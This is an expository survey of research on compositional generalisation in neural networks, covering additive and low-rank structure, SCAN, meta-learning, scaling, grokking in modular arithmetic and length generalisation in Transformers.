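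The proof needs several other conditions. Different states of an object must produce different images. The training support must be connected, since otherwise the first block could stand for one object in one region and for another object elsewhere. The image must also depend on the latent variables in a sufficiently nonlinear way. If the image were a linear function of two objects' heights, z₁ and z₂, the network could use z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ as its latent variables. The decoder would still be additive, but neither variable would describe a single object.

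In the experiment, two balls moved up and down, and no training image showed both in the upper half, so the training data covered an L-shaped region of the possible heights. Lachapelle and colleagues scored each network by how closely the ranking of its latent variables matched the ranking of the true heights, with 100 as a perfect score. Additive decoders averaged 91.5 and non-additive ones 70.6. On images with both balls in the upper half, the scores were 89.5 and 73.7, and only the additive decoder could generate such images.

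Additivity is a strict requirement for images because it rules out one object hiding another. Lachapelle and colleagues removed images with overlapping balls from a second dataset for this reason. They also point out that the decoders in most object-based models are not additive, because they normalise each object's contribution to a pixel against those of the other objects.

Components can overlap in the setting of *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023). The target is C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂), …), where each function φ produces one component and C combines them. The learner is given C and the true latent variables, and has to learn each φ. The training data must include every state of every component and be varied enough to show how each component affects the output. For example, if a foreground figure covers part of a background figure,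 each pixel of the background figure must be visible in at least one training image for each state of that figure.

Wiedemer and colleagues' main experiment resembles the table. One of two figures stayed in a base state while the other varied in position, shape, size and colour. The foreground figure had two base states, so that everything behind it was visible at some point. They compared a single network with a network of about as many weights that drew the figures separately and then combined them.

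| Training data | Network | R² on combinations like those in training | R² on all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One figure varies at a time | Single network | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| One figure varies at a time | Separate components | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| The same, with a gap in one figure's positions | Separate components | 0.954 | 0.895 |
| Both figures always in similar states | Separate components | 0.867 | 0.589 |

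An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative R² is worse than always predicting the average image. The single network fitted its training data almost as well as the other network, so the difference comes from how each extrapolated. When the training data left out a range of one figure's positions, the errors rose exactly in that range. When the figures were always in similar states, the foreground hid some parts of the background in every training image.

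The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In one variant, the components also had a transparency value, so no training set could meet the visibility condition, yet R² on all combinations still reached 0.979. The more serious limit is that C must be known in advance. Wiedemer and colleagues think this requirement is approximately met for objects in a scene or instruments in a piece of music, but not for language, where a learner would have to discover how the parts combine.

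### Low-rank tables

The multiplicative answer, 15, comes from assuming instead that each entry is a row factor times a column factor. The rank of a table is the smallest number of such multiplicative tables that add up to it. A multiplicative table therefore has rank 1, and an additive one has rank at most 2, because u(i) + v(j) = u(i) × 1 + 1 × v(j). An additive table plus the interaction 0.5(i − 1)(j − 1) has rank at most 3.

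Divide a table of rank r into four blocks, with A at the top left, B at the top right, C at the bottom left and D at the bottom right. If A is an r-by-r block that also has rank r, then

D = C A⁻¹ B,

so the other three blocks determine D completely. With r = 1, A is the single cell with value 3, and the formula gives 9 × 5/3 = 15. For r = 3, the first three rows and columns contain 51 cells, exactly the number of degrees of freedom of a 10-by-10 table of rank 3. From those cells, a learner who assumed rank 3 could recover the hidden interaction and return 32 in cell (7, 8), provided the corner block had rank 3. The larger family includes the truth in all three versions of the example, but it needs almost three times as much data.

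Matrix completion is the problem of filling in missing entries in a low-rank table. *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (2023) develops the connection between this problem and predicting outputs for new combinations of inputs. It leaves open whether its results extend to more general patterns of missing data.

### Turning distance into a new combination

A method from Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, uses low rank to predict beyond the range of a single input. It writes a new input x as a training input x′, called the anchor, plus the difference Δ = x − x′. The method then looks for an anchor such that a similar difference also occurred between two training inputs. Both the anchor and the difference are then familiar, and only their combination is new. The predictor has the form

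f(Δ)·g(x′),

where f and g are networks that each output a list of p numbers. This is a continuous version of a table of rank p, with differences as rows and anchors as columns.

Many simple functions have this form. The line 2 + 3(x′ + Δ) equals (2 + 3x′) × 1 + 3 × Δ, which has rank 2. A sine wave also has rank 2, since sin(x′ + Δ) = sin x′ cos Δ + cos x′ sin Δ, and a parabola has rank 3. A learner can therefore extrapolate any of them without the type of function being specified in advance, as long as p is large enough and the data determine the factors.

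However, training inputs in [0, 1] have differences between −1 and 1, so an anchor plus a familiar difference can only reach from −1 to 2. An input of x = 100 is too far from every anchor, even if the target is a straight line. The method also needs a representation of the inputs in which equal differences stand for similar changes.

The guarantee has the same block structure as the formula for D. Training pairs must cover three of the four blocks of anchors and differences, and test pairs may then fall in the fourth. If the fit on the training data is already good enough, the mean squared error on the test data is at most

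training error × κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴).

κ measures how thinly the training data cover the three blocks, M is the target's maximum size, and σ² measures how much the true factors vary within the top-left block. With κ = 2 and M = 2σ, the multiplier is 4,100. This makes the bound numerically loose, but the test error still goes to zero as the training error does. Near the limit of the method's range, the usable blocks become small, the factors barely vary within them, and the multiplier grows very quickly. Netanyahu and colleagues applied the method to regression problems and to a simulated robot that had to reach new goals.

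### Finding the scale on which effects add

With one number per cell, we cannot tell whether the value in cell (7, 8) of the table should be 11 or 15. With repeated measurements we sometimes can, because their spread gives extra information. If the measurements in every cell follow a bell curve of the same width, and we assume that row and column effects shift that curve, then the effects add on the original scale and the median in cell (7, 8) is 11. If the logarithms of the measurements follow such a curve instead, the same assumption makes the effects add on the logarithmic scale, and the median is 15.

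von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, generalise this idea to experiments that switch off genes and record the activity of thousands of others. In their model, each cell of the organism has a hidden state z, each intervention adds a fixed shift to z, and an unknown function turns z into the measurements. The effects can interact strongly in the measurements even though they add in the hidden state.

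They prove that the data determine the hidden states and the shifts, up to a rotation, under four main conditions. The function must be smooth and invertible, the hidden states must follow a normal distribution, the learner must know the number of hidden dimensions, and the training interventions must shift the state in enough independent directions. The learner can then predict the effect of any intervention whose label is a linear combination of the training labels, measured relative to the control.

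Data on switching off gene 1 and gene 2 separately are thus enough to predict the effect of switching off both, but not the effect of switching off gene 3. Even if gene 3's true shift equalled the other two combined, a model could not infer this from the label "gene 3". On real data about combinations of genes, the method of von Kügelgen and colleagues did better than earlier deep-learning approaches but only as well as its own linear version, so the flexible hidden representation brought no measurable gain there.

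Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, allow explicit interactions and still train only on data in which one input at a time is active. Their model, DExtrI, is

y = Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ g_k(β_k·x + h_k(ε)),

where ε is random noise and h_k rescales it. The first sum is an ordinary additive function. In the second, each g_k is a curve applied to a weighted sum of inputs plus noise, as in the engression model of Shen and Meinshausen. Because g_k is curved, its inputs interact.

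Single-drug data can reveal an interaction, as an example with one curve g and no additive terms shows. Suppose that the median response is 1 without treatment and 2.7 under drug A, and that 84% of untreated responses lie below 2.7. Drug A then raises the median response by as much as noise raises an untreated response at the 84th percentile. A adds the same amount inside g when drug B is present, so the median under both drugs equals the 84th percentile under B alone. If g is the exponential function, the noise is standard normal and B is as strong as A, the median under both drugs is 7.4. Adding the two drugs' separate effects on the median would give only 2.7 + 2.7 − 1 = 4.4.

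The full theorem identifies the response for every combination of inputs within their observed ranges, under restrictive conditions. The noise must be unbounded and must always push the interaction part of the response in the same direction. No two interactions may involve the same set of inputs, and the noise must enter different interactions at different rates of growth. The curves g_k must be built from exponentials and cannot be polynomials, so the theorem does not cover the product 0.5(i − 1)(j − 1) from the table. The networks that Šola and colleagues train do not enforce all of these conditions.

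The results on real data are mixed. In a cancer-drug screen with 11,856 single-drug measurements for training and 358,560 measurements of combinations for testing, DExtrI had a mean squared error of 1.05, compared with 1.48 for engression, 1.68 for an additive network and 2.52 for an ordinary network. These errors are in units of the variance of the training responses, so even DExtrI's error was about as large as the variance of the single-drug responses. In a second, much larger screen, the additive network had the lowest error, 0.73, and DExtrI, at 0.82, did slightly worse than the ordinary network.

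Šola and colleagues also predicted the error rates of small neural networks from five of their settings, after 39 experiments that changed one setting at a time. DExtrI had the lowest error on seven of eight tasks, though the additive network was within 8% of it on three of those. On the eighth, DExtrI's error of 3.38 was the highest of the five methods, compared with 1.83 for engression. Šola and colleagues attribute this to an unusually flat response, which leaves few interactions to model.

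## Recombining known words, objects and facts

In an additive table, each part of an input contributes a separate amount to the output, whereas words can change what other words contribute. "Twice" repeats the command before it, and "left" changes the direction of a movement, so a learner has to discover how the parts combine as well as what each part means.

### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument starts from the observation that human abilities come in clusters. Nobody understands "John loves Mary" without also being able to understand "Mary loves John". Someone who sees that "A and B" implies A can apply this to any two statements. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by proposing that thoughts are built from reusable parts, and that the mind operates on the structure of a thought regardless of what its parts mean. A neural network only strengthens or weakens connections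 between its units, so its design doesn't guarantee that a network that learns one sentence will also understand the other.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Wovdt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) points out that the argument is compatible with a network implementing a symbol system. A single network that handled new combinations would therefore not refute the argument, but a training method that reliably produced such networks would. This suggests training a network on data that contains every part but only some of the combinations, then testing it on the rest.

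### SCAN

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2018) built a dataset called SCAN for this purpose. A network has to translate each command into a list of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The dataset has 20,910 commands, made from thirteen words, and six possible actions. They tested 180 designs of recurrent network, which reads a command one word at a time. The table gives the accuracy of the best design in each test.

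| Commands held out of training | Best accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| All that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

The random test is easier than its small training samples suggest. One network scored about 93% after training on 4% of the commands, and about 54% after training on 2%. But even the 2% sample contained every command without "and" or "after" that occurred in the test, so the network mostly had to join two commands it had already seen.

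In the last two tests, the training data contained "turn left" or "jump" only as a complete command. The scores differed greatly because the action LTURN also occurs in the translations of commands such as "walk left", so the networks were trained on it in many contexts, whereas JUMP occurred only in the translation of "jump". The network's internal representations show that it had not learned to treat "jump" as a verb like the others. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to "look", but the closest command to "jump" scored only 0.15.

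We can arrange the commands in a table with a row for each verb and a column for each context, such as "… twice". The row for "jump" has one filled cell. In an additive table, that cell would determine the rest of the row. But a recurrent network can also represent a verb that combines with contexts in its own way, and the data don't strictly rule out that "jump" is one. Lake and Baroni accept that the network may have lacked evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added some combined "jump" commands to the training data. The network learned to use the new verb, but it needed many examples. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands was 38.3% with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32.

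A small translation experiment gave a similar result. A network trained on 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" with its French translation correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy", such as "he is not daxy". It correctly translated all eight matching sentences with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions in training.

Later benchmarks apply the same idea to more realistic language. In CFQ, for example, a model must turn an English question into a database query that answers it. *\*-CFQ* (2020) extended the benchmark with larger training sets and found that held-out combinations remained difficult at every size, although more data kept reducing errors.

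### Training on a new language every time

In SCAN, "jump" always means JUMP, so a network can do well in training by memorising what each word does in each context. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Lake and Baroni prevented this with meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. Each training episode used a different miniature language with eight invented words and outputs made of six colours. Some words stood for colours, and others for operations such as repeating the preceding word three times. The network, a standard Transformer, received a few translated examples and a new phrase to translate. Because the words' meanings changed between episodes, the network had to work them out from the examples.

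Lake and Baroni also gave people a task of this kind. They reported that the network matched or exceeded people at systematic generalisation, and presented the result as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

Wovdt and colleagues dispute this on two grounds. First, they argue that the test languages were less novel than they seemed, because they combined operations from the same set as the training languages. If we ignore which invented word stands for which operation, 179 of the 200 validation episodes repeated a combination of operations from the 100,000 training episodes. Second, they argue that the network made unsystematic errors. When they ran it ten times on every phrase, its accuracy in the three worst episodes was 41%, 52% and 54%. In the worst one, it confused a word meaning "twice" with a word meaning "thrice".

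Because of the overlap, the experiment does not show that the network can learn an unfamiliar kind of operation. But the network still had to work out which word stood for which operation and apply that operation to new phrases, which is close to what the "jump" test required. The errors are weaker evidence, because they come from the worst episodes. In the episode with "twice" and "thrice", the word for "twice" appeared in only one example, which also contained the word for "thrice". Wovdt and colleagues reply that a systematic reasoner would at least suspect that two different words have different meanings. Their wider claim, that no neural network has yet learned systematic compositional abilities, needs more support than the errors of one small network.

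### How many combinations a network needs

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested whether ordinary networks, trained in the ordinary way, improve on new combinations as they get larger and see more tasks. They built each task from a set of modules, each of which is a matrix of weights Θ. A task selects a few modules, gives each a strength z between 0.5 and 1, and computes

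y = Ω ReLU(z₁Θ₁x + z₂Θ₂x + …),

where Ω is a matrix shared by all tasks. The modules add up inside the brackets, but the ReLU makes their effects on y interact. The learner receives x and a description of the task, and has to predict y. There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16, even before counting the strengths.

Large enough networks handled new combinations of three modules almost perfectly. R² was 1.00 when the task description listed the modules or named them in a sentence, and 0.97 when it consisted only of example inputs and outputs. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks did better if they had enough data, even though they could memorise more.

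Redhardt and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They prove that some network can approximate every task in such a family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorising the tasks takes exponentially many. The general solution therefore needs fewer neurons when there are many modules. The theorem doesn't show that training will find this solution, which the third premise of the argument from structure requires.

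The training tasks must also meet two conditions. Every module must appear in training, and no group of modules may appear only with one another. If the second condition fails, different sets of modules can produce the same training tasks but different new tasks, as with the two disconnected blocks of the additive table. Performance dropped when Redhardt and colleagues broke either condition, and also when some modules were rare. Making a few modules very common did not lower performance.

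Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, ran a similar test on images. They trained networks to name two attributes, such as colour and shape, each with n possible values. In training, each value appeared with only k values of the other attribute. With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were almost perfect on the six combinations in the training data, but accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on the other three, depending on the dataset.

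Four times as many images of the same combinations hardly helped, and accuracy on new combinations was still 60–80% lower. However, this experiment used k = 1, so each colour always appeared with the same shape. If every red object is a square, no number of images can show whether the label "red" refers to the colour or the shape. This is a failure of identifiability, so the result is little evidence about the value of more data in general. The failures at k = 2 are more informative because each colour appeared with two shapes.

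Adding new combinations to the training data improved accuracy on the combinations left out. Accuracy was about 60–80% when the training data covered between 25% and 75% of the combinations, and it exceeded 90% on most datasets only when coverage was above 75%. At that level of coverage, the network's internal representation of an image was close to the sum of one vector for its colour and another for its shape.

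Uselis and colleagues prove that if the representation is exactly such a sum, and the vectors are independent enough, k = 2 is enough to classify every new combination. With ten colours and ten shapes, k = 2 provides 20 combinations, one more than the additive table's 19 degrees of freedom, though the combinations must still link all the colours and shapes. The networks thus needed most of their training combinations to learn an additive representation, and a network that already had one would need very few. CLIP and DINOv2, two large models pretrained on other images, have partly additive representations. With k = 2, the best of the pretrained models exceeded 90% on some attributes in every dataset, but none was perfect.

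The percentage of possible combinations in the training data can be a misleading guide to how well a model will generalise. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a robot that learned one third of the possible commands made from a verb, an adjective and a noun. It succeeded on 85.1% of the commands it had not learned when the vocabulary had 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, but on only 29% when it had 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns. The larger vocabulary gave it 60 training commands, an average of 10 per verb, while the smaller one gave it 16, an average of 4 per verb. The SCAN results for "jump" also depended on how many contexts the network had seen.

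Larger networks don't always help. *COGITAO* (2025) trained models with 1 million to 25 million parameters on 100,000 visual puzzles and found that increasing model size did not significantly improve performance on new combinations of operations. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) studied two-step questions, in which the answer to the first step is needed for the second. In its theory, a vocabulary of n symbols requires about n to a power between 2 and 2.5 training examples, so doubling the vocabulary takes four to six times as many. In experiments, the exponents were the same for GPT-2 models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. These results are compatible with those of Redhardt and colleagues, who found gains from size when the data were already sufficient.

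### Laws that the facts leave open

Facts can also combine. If Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carl's father, then Ann is Carl's grandmother. In *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, Rydel (2026) works out when a set of training facts determines a rule of this kind, using a model simple enough to analyse exactly.

The model gives each object a position and each relation a displacement. If relation x leads from a to b, then a + x should equal b, and training reduces the errors in these equations. If x followed by y is always equivalent to a third relation, z, the model has to learn the law x + y = z, which is not built in.

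The training facts can leave the law undetermined, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let a = 0, x = 2 and y = 3, so that x leads from a to b = 2 and y leads from b to c = 5. The only training fact about z is that it leads from d to e, where d = 0 and e occurs in no other fact. Then z = 5 with e = 5 fits perfectly, but so does z = 9 with e = 9. More training on these facts can't rule out either solution, because both already have zero error.

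Now add the fact that z leads from a to c. The errors of three facts combine to give the error in the law:

(a + x − b) + (b + y − c) − (a + z − c) = x + y − z.

If each bracket is zero, the right-hand side must be zero too, so z = 5. In this model, a true law is identifiable exactly when some weighted sum of the training equations produces it in this way. Without the extra fact, no such sum existed, because nothing could cancel e.

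Rydel tested the effect of this linking fact in 200 artificial worlds. The networks were linear, with one, two or three layers, and their positions and displacements had 16 dimensions. Each network first learned facts that did not determine the law. Rydel then trained two copies of it for another 2,000 passes through the data, one with a single linking fact added and one without. The table shows how many of the held-out facts about z the copies then predicted correctly.

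| Layers | With the linking fact | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.4% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 100.0% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 2.6% |

Every pass included the linking fact, so the networks trained on it thousands of times. The single-layer networks were still learning, and all of them eventually reached 90%.

In another experiment, networks learned two groups of nine objects separately and then received one fact connecting them. Before receiving this fact, the networks correctly answered about one or fewer of 80 held-out comparisons between the groups. After 30,000 more passes, they answered between 77.8 and 80 correctly. The test supplied the number of steps along each relation, so the networks did not have to find the path. In most runs the network forgot at least one earlier fact, but it recovered in all but one of those runs.

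Even an identifiable law can be slow to learn, because training corrects some combinations of errors much more slowly than others. In the single-layer networks, the slowest of 16 laws took 5.4 times as long to learn as the fastest, and the theory predicted these times accurately. A network may therefore fail on a held-out combination either because it needs more training or because the data don't determine the answer. Researchers can use the algebra to distinguish these cases before training starts.

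One fact could have such a large effect because the model assigns each relation the same displacement everywhere, so correcting z for one pair of objects corrects it for every pair. The recurrent networks in SCAN had no such constraint on verbs and needed dozens of "jump" commands. Rydel's results cover only linear networks and additive laws, and do not show whether the theory predicts anything about language models.

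### Structured representations and new combinations

A sum of word vectors can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". A network that understands sentences must also record which word is the subject and which is the object. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that trained networks do this with a tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky published in 1990. This method assigns a vector to each word and to each role. For each word in the sentence, it multiplies every entry of the word's vector by every entry of its role's vector to get a matrix, then adds the matrices together. In the simplest case, with A = 1 and C = 3, the sequence CA becomes (3, 1) and AC becomes (1, 3).

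To test the proposal, McCoy and colleagues trained a substitute to imitate the vectors inside a network. The substitute builds its vectors by this formula, up to a linear transformation. When they put these vectors into the original network, its behaviour changed little. This was true both for small networks trained on lists and for seven large language models. When they edited the vectors to move "clever" from the subject to the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

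This makes the failures on new combinations puzzling, because networks that store words and roles separately should be able to handle a familiar word in a new role. One of McCoy and colleagues' tests shows that language models represent such combinations in a regular way, but not that they would handle one missing from their own training data. McCoy and colleagues trained the substitute on sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still produced the right vectors when "scientist" was the subject. The language models themselves, however, had almost certainly been trained on many sentences with "scientist" as the subject.

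The other experiments suggest three ways a network can have separate parts and still fail. First, it may not represent a new word the way it represents similar words. In SCAN, the representation of "jump" did not resemble that of any other verb. Second, the network may lose the separation in later layers. Redhardt and colleagues gave some networks a task description that listed the modules separately, and in those that failed on new combinations, a linear readout could no longer recover the modules from the deeper layers. Third, the information may be present but the output layer may not use it correctly. In the image experiments, at moderate coverage, a classifier trained on all the combinations could read both attributes from the network's features almost perfectly, but the network itself made many mistakes on unseen combinations. One way this can happen is Lippl and Stachenfeld's memorisation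 leak, in which a model stores part of an answer under the exact combination.

Redhardt and colleagues also tested image generators, using prompts such as "a panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". The models more often drew the correct image for the kinds of prompt whose elements were easier to read from the models' internal activity. This relationship accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success, depending on the model. It is only a correlation, though, and could arise because prompts that are hard in general lower both measures.

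### Rewards for whole answers

If a network already represents the parts, training may only need to change how likely it is to give each answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compares two ways of training language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the correct answer one token at a time. The reinforcement learning method starts from a model fine-tuned this way, samples eight complete answers to each question, and makes the better ones more likely. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if an answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise.

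Reinforcement learning helped on every benchmark, but usually by only a few percentage points. With the simple reward, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 69.0% to 71.5% on SCAN's "turn left" test, from 81.1% to 83.9% on the COGS benchmark, and from 81.1% to 83.1% on CFQ. The largest gain was on SCAN commands with long outputs, where a more detailed reward raised accuracy from 11.9% to 23.4%. Pretraining on huge amounts of text did not make the "turn left" test trivial, since both models stayed below 80%. The best recurrent network in 2018 had scored 90.3%, but the comparison is loose because that network was the best of 180 designs and its training data repeated "turn left" very often.

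After supervised training, the models' wrong answers often copied structures that were common in the training data. Reinforcement learning reduced this tendency. But when Fu and Liu sampled many answers to each question, models trained either way were about equally likely to produce at least one correct answer. This suggests that the reward mainly raised the ranking of correct answers that the model could already produce.

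### Combining tasks outside the network

A different approach is to let a program do the combining. A harness is software that decides what a language model reads and carries out the model's instructions. In a Recursive Language Model (RLM), the model writes code that keeps a long document outside its own input, cuts it into pieces, and calls fresh copies of the model on each piece. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, argue that this can turn an unfamiliar task into a series of familiar ones, where "familiar" means that the model can handle the inputs reliably, whether or not similar ones occurred in its training data.

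They trained a Qwen model to find texts with a similar writing style and then tested it on finding similar mathematics problems. The two tasks share a strategy but have very different content. Without a harness, the model improved in training but transferred poorly. With the RLM harness, performance on the new task rose along with performance in training. (The harness also helped with longer inputs.)

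Training did not always transfer so well. Reinforcement learning on short tasks raised a stronger Qwen model's average on eight harder benchmarks only from 46.1 to 48.5. The average reached 58.5 after supervised training on artificial tasks, which the language model Claude Opus 5.5 had written to share a solution with each benchmark. This larger gain depends on knowing in advance which strategies the benchmarks will require.

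Zhang and colleagues then tested directly whether the trained model could combine tasks it could already solve. They took 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time and joined them in random chains of four, in which each correct answer unlocked the next task. If the four results were independent, the model would complete about 90% of the chains, but it completed 55.2%. After further training to solve one task and then hand the rest to a fresh copy of itself, it completed 77.5%. Advising the original model to do this, without the further training, reduced its score to 47.2%.

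## Learning a rule that repeats: arithmetic and longer inputs

Long addition applies the same rule in every column, unlike a chain of four different tasks, which requires four skills. To test whether neural networks learn such repeating rules, researchers have asked them to fill in the missing cells of an arithmetic table and have given them inputs longer than any in the training data.

### Filling in a table

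Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so on a clock 9 + 5 = 2. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, and any other whole number can replace 12. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small Transformers on tables of such operations. The network received a random share of the cells and had to predict the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 4 comes after 3.

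In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted those cells almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly rose until about step 100,000 and became almost perfect only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this late jump grokking. The jump came later when the network had less data. For one operation, when the network had 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data made the typical wait 40–50% longer. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorised its training cells but did not learn to predict the others, even when it had 95% of the table.

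Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. Their task was addition modulo 113, with 30% of the 12,769 pairs for training, or about 3,830. Test accuracy jumped to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the data. (For a learner that already knew that each answer was a row value plus a column value modulo 113, 225 well-placed cells would have determined the whole table. The network had 17 times as many, but it also had to discover the structure.)

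### Adding angles on a circle

The network adds by rotation, and a 12-hour clock shows how. Each hour is a turn of 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, which are (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5. Two standard formulas then combine the angles:

cos(270° + 150°) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(270° + 150°) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87.

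These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The answer wraps round by itself, because 420° and 60° are the same point on the circle.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score of cos(30° × (9 + 5 − c)). The correct answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, so a small error could change the result. A second circle, on which each hour is a turn of 150°, widens the gap. On this circle, 2 still scores 1, but 1 and 3 score −0.87. When we add the two scores, 2 gets 2, its neighbours get 0, and the highest-scoring wrong answers get 1.

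Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles, on which each step turned by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times 360°/113. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each circle, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with this sum reduced the error on new pairs. Removing the five frequencies cut accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. This circuit is called the "Clock", but other training settings can produce a different one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes one called the "Pizza".

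The circuit formed gradually, even though the jump in accuracy looked sudden. The network first memorised the training pairs, then built the circuit alongside the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped in a third phase, when weight decay removed what the network had memorised. Both solutions fit the training data, so the learner's bias determined which one it ended up with. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or a similar penalty. But Power and colleagues' division run grokked without weight decay, so weight decay cannot be the only cause.

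Similar examples do not help with this task. Each answer occurs exactly once in every row and column of the table, so any training pair with the same first or second number as the test pair has a different answer. The network also can't use the fact that 40 and 41 are close, because it receives them as unrelated symbols.

However, the network does not extrapolate to new numbers. Each number occurred in about 68 training pairs on average, and a number missing from all of them would have had no trained place on the circles. Nanda and colleagues drew the training pairs at random from the whole table, so the test pairs lie inside the training support.

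Drawing the training cells at random matters. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, ran a similar experiment on addition modulo 59. A network trained on a random 80% of the addition table can complete it perfectly. Hu and colleagues instead removed a solid square containing 8% of the cells and trained on the rest. In five repetitions, the networks failed on parts of the square, even though every row and column still had many training cells and the additive rule would have determined the missing ones. The networks had fitted the training cells without learning a rule that covered the whole table.

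### Why a rule for ten digits can fail on twenty

Length generalisation means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any seen in training. A network that adds 10-digit numbers perfectly can fail on 20-digit numbers.

One difficulty is keeping track of position. A Transformer processes all the symbols in its input at once, so it needs a signal for where each one is, often a learned list of numbers for each position. If no training input reaches position 40, training never adjusts the numbers for that position. The network can also learn the wrong relation between positions. Suppose the input is two numbers of the same length separated by a plus sign. Matching digits are 11 places apart when the numbers have 10 digits and 21 places apart when they have 20, so a network that has learned to look 11 places back would find the wrong digit in the longer sum.

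Another reason is that networks can learn shortcuts. A column passes on a carry from the column to its right only if its own two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten with random digits. A network that looks just three columns to the right can therefore work out the carry in 999 columns out of 1,000. It will fail on a sum such as 9,999,999 + 1, but such sums are rare in random training data.

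The third reason is that a Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a procedure that takes one step per digit needs more steps than the layers can perform once the input is long enough.

### Short programs

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a way to predict which tasks avoid these problems. They started from RASP, a programming language whose operations match what a Transformer can do. Each line of a program needs at most one Transformer layer. Their restricted version, RASP-L, has no loops. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

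Zhou et al. (2023) conjectured that a Transformer that has fully learned its training data is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions. A single Transformer must be able to do the task at every length, the task must have a short RASP-L program, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs. The condition on the data is a form of identifiability. The condition on program length assumes that Transformers favour functions with short RASP-L programs.

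In a simple counting task, the prompt contains two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and the network must write 2, 3, 4, 5. A program can do this for any length by reading the last number written, stopping if it equals the second number in the prompt, and otherwise writing the next number. Networks trained on sequences of many lengths learned the task well, but those trained on a single length didn't generalise at all.

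| Task | Short program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Yes | Trained up to length 60, near perfect up to 150 |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | Yes | Trained up to length 10, median accuracy 50% at 60 |
| Copying symbols that are all different | Yes | Trained up to length 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sorting | Yes | Trained up to length 35, strong at 50 |
| Copying a string of two symbols | No | Failed |
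| Addition | No | No better than chance with 5 more symbols |
| Parity | No | No better than chance with 5 more symbols |

The two copying tasks differ in whether symbols can repeat, and this small difference changes how the network can copy. If all the symbols are different, the network can take the last symbol it wrote, find it in the original string, and write the symbol that follows. In a string such as "abaaba", each symbol occurs several times, so the network has to keep track of its exact position in the string.

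Zhou and colleagues then changed the hard tasks so that short programs could solve them. For addition, they labelled the digits and reversed the answer, so 54 + 37 became "a5b4 + a3b7", with the answer "b1a9". The network could then match digits by label at any length and work out each carry from the digit it had just written. Most networks trained on sums of slightly more than 40 digits added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through every column. With labels but no reversal, they failed on such carries until the training data included carry chains of every length. For parity, the researchers had the network write after each 1 whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Every network trained on lengths up to 40 was then perfect at length 50.

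These successes depend on the experimenters supplying the labels at test time too. Written steps can also lower accuracy, as they did on the task of finding the most frequent symbol, because producing the steps took a more complicated program than the task itself.

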